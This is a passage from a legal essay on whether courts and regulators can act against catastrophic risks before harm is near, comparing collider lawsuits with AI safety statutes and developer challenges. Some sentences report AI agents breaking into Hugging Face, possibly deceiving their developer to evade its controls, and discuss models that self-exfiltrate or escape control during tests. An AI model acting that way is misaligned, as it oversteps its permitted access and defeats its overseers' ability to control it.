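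In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii, this time to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The collider is a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva that belongs to CERN, the European physics laboratory. They alleged that it could produce a strangelet, or a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a magnetic monopole (a particle with only one magnetic pole) that would set off another runaway reaction. They focused on the American agencies that had helped pay for it. According to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, one plaintiff said he had added CERN as a defendant to save expenses, without knowing whether it would appear in court.

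Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because NEPA applies only to a "major Federal action", and she found that U.S. involvement in the collider did not qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor therefore held that she had no jurisdiction, and she did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether the collider was dangerous. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that NEPA did not allow a federal court to hear it.

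The plaintiffs would have gained little by winning, because NEPA would have required only a pause while the government wrote an environmental impact statement (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*).

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, lack of standing. Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that an order against the American agencies would not have stopped the collider, because CERN controlled it and had never been properly served. The opinion is three pages long and does not bind later courts.

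According to Tan, an editor at a technology law review, the government also argued that the injury was not personal to Sancho, because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. Neither court adopted this argument, so the case is not precedent for denying standing just because a danger threatens everyone.

### The German ruling

European plaintiffs also had difficulty suing CERN. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons, as Johnson recounts.

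A German citizen living in Zurich sued the German government instead. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used safely. She argued that Germany's constitution, which protects life and health, required the government to act until someone disproved the danger by experiment. After losing in the administrative courts, she took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

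The judges accepted more of her legal theory than any American court had. They excused her from finishing the main case first, partly because the collider would reach the disputed energy before that case ended and, if she was right, the harm to her would be irreversible. They also said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Justice Ryan had proposed a similar rule in the Illinois landfill case. The German judges went further for harm on an apocalyptic scale, saying that current science must practically rule it out. If experts seriously discuss a comprehensible way it could happen, the state must take precautions, or stop taking part if it is involved.

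She still lost, because the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as quoted in an English report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Her explanation of how the collider would cause the disaster relied partly on ideas that she herself said nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges required a coherent explanation however large the alleged harm, reasoning that otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

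This requirement is the minimum that Ryan's rule needs, but the judges set it by the quality of the explanation rather than a number. This avoids a dispute over whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion but leaves open how good an explanation has to be.

In the judges' view, the government had to assess the competing theories and courts could check only whether it had done so responsibly, so they did not weigh the physics themselves. An appeals court in Münster came closer to weighing it in 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the state justice ministry as saying that, given CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, a hazard was "impossible". The court was thus relying on the defendant's side of the argument. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, who wrote the 2008 report, gave their address as CERN's Theory Division.

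### How a judge could test a safety report

Johnson gives several reasons why courts seldom decide whether an activity is too dangerous. Judges are used to resolving uncertainty about the law. When homeowners sue to stop an airport from extending its hours, everyone knows there will be more noise, and the dispute is over whether the homeowners have a right to prevent it. In a collider case, the uncertainty is about what will happen. Negligence law also requires an injury, so a careless driver who hits nobody is not liable to anyone. And people who fear an accident usually turn to the police, a regulator or a legislator, so judges have few precedents.

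Some courts, however, have intervened because an activity was dangerous. One federal court blocked a plan to put a homeless shelter next to a psychiatric hospital because it endangered patients, and a New Jersey court protected a telephone worker from her colleagues' tobacco smoke. Johnson concludes that courts can forbid an activity merely because it is unreasonably dangerous. He sees a greater problem in deciding whom to believe in a collider case, since almost every qualified expert either hopes to work with the machine or is afraid of it.

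The laboratory's director appointed four physicists to study RHIC's safety, and they concluded that they could "decisively rule out" a strangelet disaster. They argued in part that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been striking the moon for billions of years, and that if collisions like RHIC's could create a dangerous strangelet, the moon would probably be gone.

This argument sets an upper limit on the risk but doesn't prove that the risk is zero. According to Johnson, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent calculated that the limit was about 1 in 10,000 under one set of the panel's assumptions, which the panel had called "a comfortable margin of error". For comparison, US regulators may act against a company's product over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 700,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected,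 the panel recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable".

A judge cannot redo such calculations but can examine how the experts reached their conclusion. Johnson proposes looking for weak theory, errors in the work, credulity or neglect, and bias. RHIC offers an example of each:

- Frank Wilczek, a member of the panel, had dismissed the danger of black holes on assumptions that later work in string theory undermined.
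- Kent found a basic mathematical mistake in a second safety study, by three physicists at CERN.
- The Energy Department later upgraded the collider and extended its program without a new safety assessment.
- One panel member called the safety question "absurd" and said the director needed a report to protect the laboratory's reputation, while the CERN physicists worked for a laboratory that was planning a similar experiment.

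Outsiders can find errors too. In 2004 Kent, a physicist, published his own figure as 1 in 5,000. Johnson, a law professor, repeated it, then later tried to derive it from the panel's paper and could not. He wrote to Kent, who corrected it to 1 in 10,000.

But Johnson's tests measure how far to trust a safety assurance, not how dangerous the machine is. RHIC would have done badly on several of them, though even its critics mostly thought the risk was tiny. A judge who finds a safety report unreliable has good reason to order an independent one, but much less reason to order a permanent halt.

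In his later article, Johnson argues that judges should review an agency's dangerous experiments without deferring to the agency. The government's immunity now blocks most suits over such experiments, and the main statute that waives it for accidents allows only damages, not injunctions. Private AI developers have no such immunity, and Ezra's reason for deferring to NASA does not apply to them. But NEPA, which gave the Cassini plaintiffs a federal claim, does not cover a company that trains a model with its own money.

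### Colliders and AI systems

The colliders' builders and nearly all physicists said there was no danger, so the plaintiffs were asking judges to side with a few dissenters. Several AI executives, however, say their own industry does pose a danger, as the California complaint emphasizes. A German court could hardly dismiss that concern by saying that experts do not discuss it. A physicist with a career at CERN also had reason to play down the risk, whereas an executive who admits a risk exposes the company to lawsuits. But the admission may impress investors by suggesting that the product will be powerful, so a judge should be cautious about it too.

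Even a sincere admission does not include an account of how a particular machine would cause the harm, which the German complainant also could not supply. CERN had at least published the collider's design, including the energy of each proton beam (7 trillion electronvolts), and planned a date for switching it on. Physicists could calculate what would happen at that energy and check the answer against cosmic rays. Nobody can do this for an AI system whose design is not settled. That hurts the developer as well as the plaintiff, because the developer cannot use the physicists' best argument, that similar collisions had already happened in nature many times without disaster.

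An order would also have been easier to write for the collider than for AI. The German complainant asked for a cap at an energy that earlier machines had reached, much as the nonprofits in California want to freeze AI at the level of existing systems. A judge could have stated the collider cap in electronvolts, but AI capability has no such unit.

Skeptics can fairly say that the alarms were false. Cassini went on to study Saturn for 13 years. The Large Hadron Collider has not destroyed anything, and in July 2012 its scientists announced a new particle. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) called it a possible Higgs boson, and later measurements confirmed that it was one. A permanent injunction against the collider would have prevented this discovery to avoid a danger that almost certainly did not exist.

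The fears had "lost steam" after two years of uneventful research, according to Live Science's *No planet eating black hole from atom smasher court says* (2012). But uneventful running is weak evidence of safety, because a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would also run without incident 9,999 times out of 10,000. And if one of these suits had been right about the end of the world and failed, nobody would be left to record it, so people would see only false alarms whether or not the risks were real. The cosmic ray argument is a much better reason to think the colliders were safe.

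The harm an injunction does depends on how long it lasts. In 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider's first collisions, a faulty electrical connection tore part of the machine from its anchors and delayed the experiments by more than a year, as Johnson describes. The collider still went on to find the Higgs boson. A one-year injunction to allow an independent safety review would have delayed the research about as long. An AI developer would lose more from such a pause if its competitors kept working. CERN's nearest rival had a machine with one-seventh of the energy, but a leading AI company's rivals may be only months behind.

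## Must lawmakers and regulators wait until AI harm is near?

An American legislature may restrict an activity that has hurt nobody, and it does not have to prove that harm is near. Courts uphold an ordinary safety law if legislators could rationally have believed that it would help. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute over cable television franchises, the Supreme Court wrote that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Predictions too vague to give Hunt standing could therefore still support a statute. Courts demand more when a law burdens a right such as free speech, so developers have good reason to frame their objections to AI rules as speech claims.

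Legislatures have sometimes regulated a technology before anyone had it. Congress required licenses for civilian nuclear power plants in 1954, three years before the first large American plant opened. California banned the cloning of human beings in 1997, before anyone had cloned one. More often, legislators act after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that a similar delay with AI that exceeds human intelligence could be fatal.

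Unlike a legislature, an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency could require approval for AI models without a new law, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it hands over decisions of great economic and political importance. If Congress passes such a law, its wording will determine how near the harm must be before the agency can act.

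### Lead in gasoline and benzene at work

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and environmental lawyers argued over that wording in the 1970s. Refiners had been adding lead to gasoline since 1923. Everyone agreed that enough lead is toxic, but people also absorbed it from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from exhaust. The EPA found a "significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and told refiners to cut the lead in steps over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

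In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. They won before a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, but the full court then ruled for the agency by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed, so a power to act on danger must be a power to act before harm occurs. He contrasted the act's wording about danger with another section, under which the EPA could list a pollutant only if it had "an adverse effect" on health.

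Wright also refused to attach a fixed probability to the word "endanger". The graver the harm, he wrote, the smaller the risk that justifies regulation. This is much the same as Justice Ryan's rule in the Illinois landfill case, except that Wright had a majority behind him. Neither rule sets a minimum probability. If a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths is enough to justify regulation, so is a 1 in 1 million chance of 10 million deaths. Wright did not have to rely on so small a probability, because doctors understood lead poisoning well and the EPA had found the risk to be significant.

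The Supreme Court set something like a lower limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without showing that workers faced a significant risk at 10. It reasoned that nobody had established a safe level for a carcinogen, so employers should go as low as they feasibly could. The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices in the majority said that the agency must first find a "significant risk". They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from gasoline vapor significant.

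These justices did not require precise calculations, and they allowed cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. OSHA did the missing analysis and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

Under the Benzene test, an agency must show that a significant *risk* is more likely than not, which is much easier than showing that *harm* is more likely than not. Suppose an AI regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a planned system carries a 1 percent risk of killing any given person, and a 40 percent chance that it carries no risk. Each person's overall chance of being killed is 0.6 percent. A judge applying *Winter* would refuse a preliminary injunction because harm is unlikely. But the regulator could pass the Benzene test, because there is probably a risk ten times as large as the justices' figure of 1 in 1,000.

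An AI regulator could easily repeat OSHA's mistake of treating the lack of a known safe level as proof of danger. It would do so by arguing only that nobody knows how to control a more capable system. The regulator would need to support that argument with test results or reasoned expert estimates.

Wright also gave the EPA's reading of its statute "great deference". Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so Congress would be wise to state a precautionary standard plainly. It did this for fuel additives in 1977, when it changed the test to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

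### What "imminent" means in emergency statutes

Emergency powers let an agency act faster than it could through rulemaking, and the statutes that grant them often use the word "imminent". The main federal law on hazardous waste allows the EPA to seek a court order when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Congress loosened this wording in 1980, changing "is presenting" to "may present".

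Courts have held that a danger can be "imminent" under this law even if nobody will be hurt soon. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil and then sued the land's earlier owners for the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the waste was already gone and no longer endangered anyone. But the justices adopted a lower court's explanation that the threat must be "present now", even if people feel its effects only later. On this reading, drums of solvent that will eventually leak into a town's wells can be an imminent danger today.

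Under pesticide law, whether harm is imminent depends on how long the agency's own proceedings take. The EPA can suspend a pesticide while it decides whether to ban it, if use in the meantime would probably cause unreasonable harm. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), about the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the D.C. Circuit said that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two of ordinary proceedings was enough. This resembles the last window of opportunity, because the test is whether the normal process would finish too late. A similar definition would suit AI well, because it would make slow procedure a reason to act early, and Mark and Scher worry that rulemaking is too slow for the pace of AI development.

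The Consumer Product Safety Commission may ask a judge to order the seizure or recall of an "imminently hazardous" product, meaning one with an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death or severe injury. The government used this power in 1987 against the makers of all-terrain vehicles, after hundreds of riders had died. The companies settled and agreed to stop selling the three-wheeled models.

Under these interpretations, the injury could be distant, but the drum, the insecticide or the vehicle already existed in every case. A regulator with similar powers over AI could act against a finished model that had escaped its developer's control, and perhaps against one in training. It would be much harder to argue that a model still being planned presents a danger now.

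### California's two bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed duties on developers before a model existed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

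Legislators weakened SB 1047's early duties in August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, writes that developers originally had to specify before training which tests they would run. Calvin says this changed because developers often cannot know that early which tests they will need.

The same amendments let the attorney general collect the main penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". "Imminent" might describe both the risk and the threat, or only the risk, in which case any threat to public safety would have been enough. Calvin says the restriction answered concerns about "premature enforcement". The amendments followed proposals from Anthropic and others, according to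 Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

The bill listed injunctions separately and did not subject them to this condition, so the attorney general could have sought one against a developer that began training without a safety protocol, even if nobody was in immediate danger. But Calvin notes that California judges grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. A court might therefore still have had to consider how near the harm was.

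For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations 30 percent. If a model took $1 billion of computing power to train, a first violation could cost $100 million. But if only one violation in a hundred led to harm or imminent risk, the expected penalty would be $1 million, and a company that saved more than that by neglecting safety could expect to save money overall.

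Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated large systems even when they did basic tasks and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He also wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Like the justices in the Benzene case, he wanted better evidence of the risk but did not ask for the harm to be closer.

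A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which mainly requires disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition does not require the harm to be near. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the attorney general does not have to show harm or imminent risk. That maximum equals the expected penalty under the vetoed bill in the example above.

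The new law does not let the state block a model, no matter how dangerous its developer admits it is. A developer that ignored its own framework would violate a statute, which might give private plaintiffs the unlawful act they need to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Developers would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

Imminence affects only how quickly a developer must report a "critical safety incident". The developer normally has 15 days after discovering the incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer initially judges whether a risk is imminent, and no court has yet interpreted the word in this law. If judges followed the hazardous-waste cases, the theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon might create an imminent risk at once, even if building the weapon would take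 a year.

Many alarming events would not require a report. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The vetoed bill was broader and would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

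### New York and Congress

New York scaled back its law in a similar way. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reduces these to $1 million and $3 million, and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident closely follow California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect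 on January 1, 2027.

Under one clause that goes further than California's law, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new state office. This is closer to registration than licensing, since the statute's list of required contents covers little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can ask for more information, but nothing in the clause lets it refuse a statement because the model is too dangerous.

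The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set national rules. In June, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a broader draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The risk therefore has to be near, but the catastrophe does not, which matches how courts read the hazardous-waste law. The bill also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in.

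The *FRONTIER Act* would have licensed private organizations to assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to Posner's formula for injunctions and depends just as heavily on numbers that nobody can check.

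Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in September 2026. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had issued safety rules (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would also ban AI that shows certain warning signs of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. The Alliance for Secure AI, which sued in November to freeze AI development, stopped short of endorsing the bill and called for a "more measured approach".

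Other members want less. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to set up a federal program for assessing AI systems, and another from two House members to require a "kill switch" that a human can operate. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election, and warned against smothering innovation. His argument for waiting was political, since the law did not require Congress to wait.

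The American proposals attach their duties to different moments in a model's life:

| Law or bill | Before or during training | At release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown ability and safety protocol before training | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Report within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework and summaries of internal risk assessments | Public report on the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
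| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement | Public report on the model | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Published framework and yearly audit | Model card (a public description of the model) | Incident report |
| Sanders-Casar (bill) | Ban on superintelligence, and plans filed before development | Government approval | Not described by Roll Call |

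Under both state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" only once it has started to train a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. A new company that has announced plans to build a superintelligence but has not started training therefore has no duties under either law. An established developer is already covered because of its earlier models, so it must have its framework and internal assessments in place while it plans the next one.

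### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can apply before a model is finished. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Because developers book computing power well in advance, they often know this before training ends.

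Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, so the Commission does not need to show that the harm is near. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious security breach in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems.

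Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That standard concerns the quality of the evidence, as in the German collider case. The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market or have it withdrawn, but the Act gives no express power to halt training.

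Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Read literally, that exclusion would leave out an unreleased model that broke into another company's servers during a test. The exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", but a developer could say that it planned a laboratory test and the model got out by accident.

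Good arguments support the wider reading. The duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that wording would mean little if the Act applied only after release. The Act's preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even though it exempts some other models that companies use only internally. A preamble guides the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the EU's courts may have to settle the point.

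The dispute matters less if the developer eventually sells the model, because the Commission can then ask how the developer managed the risks during development. It matters most if a company keeps its most capable system for itself and uses it to design the next one. Such a system might never reach the market, and on the narrow reading the Commission could not act against it even if the danger were imminent.

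## When developers challenge an AI rule, who must show that harm is near?

A developer that wants a federal court to block an AI law must show that the law will soon harm the developer. If the law restricts speech, the state may have to show that the danger it cites is real and, in a few situations, immediate. Both sides may therefore have to defend a forecast, and a judge who finds a forecast too uncertain will rule against the side that had to prove it.

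### Rules that are ready to challenge

Federal courts will not decide a dispute until it is ripe, meaning developed enough for a judge to resolve. The modern test comes from *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967). The Food and Drug Administration had ordered drug companies to print a drug's generic name on labels and advertisements every time they used the brand name, and 37 manufacturers sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone. The Supreme Court asked whether the issue was fit for decision and how much hardship a delay would cause. The issue was fit because the only question was a legal one, whether the statute authorized the rule. Delay would have caused hardship because the companies had to reprint their labels and discard old stock or risk prosecution.

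On the same day, the Court ruled in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* that cosmetics makers had sued too early. They objected to a rule that let the agency stop certifying a company's color additives if the company refused to admit inspectors. Nobody knew when or why the agency would order an inspection, and a company that refused one could challenge the penalty after the agency imposed it.

New York's RAISE Act contains duties of both kinds. Before the law takes effect, a developer could probably challenge the duty to file a disclosure statement, because the developer has to prepare the filing. A challenge to the new state office's power to request further information would probably have to wait until the office made a request.

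In *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998), the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over logging that it feared a Forest Service plan would allow. The plan made about 126,000 acres of a national forest in Ohio available for logging, but the Service still had to choose a site, study the effects and hear objections before anyone could cut a tree. The Court held unanimously that the group had sued too early, because the plan did not require anyone to do anything and the group could sue over a particular logging project later.

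A developer's announcement of a future AI system resembles that plan, since many decisions must still be made before any harm could occur. But the justices added that if an agency skips a legally required environmental study, a person injured by the omission can sue at once, because the claim "can never get riper". A legislature could create a similar claim about AI by requiring a safety study before training and giving citizens a right to enforce that duty.

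In *Trump v. New York* (2020), states challenged a presidential directive to exclude unauthorized immigrants from the population count used to divide seats in the House of Representatives. The directive applied only where feasible, and six justices held that the suit was premature because nobody knew how many people the administration could identify and exclude. The three dissenters thought the government had made its intention clear enough. The Court therefore avoided ruling on a policy that was never carried out. The administration ran out of time, and President Biden revoked the directive on his first day in office.

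### A credible threat of prosecution

A plaintiff can challenge a law without first breaking it. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Ohio election case, the plaintiff must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of prosecution. The Court treated standing and ripeness as the same question in that case.

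Christopher Kohls, who posts AI-generated political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) intended to influence elections. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit found that Kohls failed this test because he faced no credible threat. He labeled his videos as parody, and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson had standing because the law arguably covered her post. She had reposted, without a label, Kohls's video imitating Vice President Kamala Harris, and a governor and a US senator had apparently believed it was real.

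Kohls did better in California, where a federal district judge ruled for him and his fellow plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). According to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Governor Gavin Newsom had singled out Kohls's parody as illegal under a new state law.

X Corp., the social media company, also sued over the Minnesota law, arguing in part that a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Laura Provinzino held in December 2025 that X lacked standing to make this argument because it had not shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes with the intent to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her calling the company "agnostic" about its users' motives.

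A developer challenging a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, could not claim a threat of enforcement if it told the court that its next model was clearly safe enough to be legal. But it would not have to concede that the model was dangerous, because *Susan B. Anthony List* does not require plaintiffs to admit that they will break the law. It could say that it considers the model safe but that the attorney general may disagree.

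xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the Grok chatbot, passed the test when it challenged a California requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the requirement took effect, and published a brief disclosure the next day. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI plainly wanted to disclose no more than that, and California had not ruled out enforcing the requirement against it.

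Bernal still refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. xAI said the law would expose trade secrets but did not allege that its own datasets were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also declined to decide whether the law covers systems licensed from other companies, since xAI had not said that it used any, as extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show. Hunt's complaint against OpenAI had a similar fault, although vagueness kept him from getting into court at all and cost xAI only a temporary order. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training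 data?*

### Developers that sue too late

A developer that has standing but waits to sue can lose its bid for a preliminary injunction because the delay makes its harm look less urgent. Franson lost for this reason. She asked for an injunction more than 16 months after Minnesota passed the deepfake law, which she had voted for as a legislator. The Eighth Circuit acknowledged that losing the freedom to speak, even briefly, is an irreparable injury, but held that a plaintiff must still act with reasonable diligence.

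xAI ran into the same rule when it challenged another Minnesota law, which forbids companies to let users generate realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. The state enacted the law on May 7, 2026, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect. The company had a lot at stake on paper. It calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot, which matches the maximum penalty of $500,000 per violation.

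In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31, writing that X.AI's delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, MPR News (2026) reported.

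Four weeks later, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appealed. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have excused the 81-day delay or been impressed by the free speech claim. Minnesota has also moved to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users, but the trial court postponed that question (MLex, *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users*, 2026).

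The state had argued that xAI's main injury was financial, and courts usually treat financial losses as reparable. But states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, so a company that spends money to obey an invalid law cannot get it back. Several appeals courts treat compliance costs as irreparable harm for that reason.

In April 2026 xAI sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and the U.S. Justice Department joined on its side. The company and the state's attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI could renew its challenge once Colorado had issued regulations or changed the law. The legislature replaced the law in May, so a ruling on the old one would have been wasted effort.

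### Compliance costs and catastrophic risk

The disputes in these cases were about whether a law covered the plaintiff, whether the plaintiff had sued in time and whether the law was valid. Nobody doubted that a law with penalties can injure a company it covers. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court said that there is ordinarily little question about injury when the government regulates the plaintiff directly, but that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who objects to the government's failure to regulate someone else. The money a developer spends to obey a law also counts as an injury, because the state can punish disobedience, whereas under *Clapper* a citizen's spending on precautions usually does not.

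The difference remains even when the people at risk could lose more than the developer. Suppose a safety law would cost a developer $500,000 a year, and that without the law each resident of a town would face a 1 percent chance of death. At the regulators' figure of $13 million per life, each resident's expected loss is $130,000, so four residents together stand to lose more than the developer. The developer could still sue immediately, while the residents would have great difficulty suing.

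The most persuasive defense of this treatment is that a judge can check an invoice, while nobody can check the 1 percent figure. That defense weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*. Fuel producers had challenged federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers to sell more electric cars. The rules did not bind the producers, who could only predict that they would sell less fuel, but the Court held seven to two that they had standing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would feed a perception that moneyed interests get relief more easily than ordinary citizens. But the majority had decades of market evidence about how fuel sales change when cars use less fuel, and no comparable evidence exists for unbuilt AI systems.

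Another defense is that the state is coercing the developer, while nobody is coercing the residents. This resembles Ferzan's argument about self-defense, and it explains why constitutional law readily protects people from the government. It is less convincing when a private company exposes the residents to a risk they never accepted.

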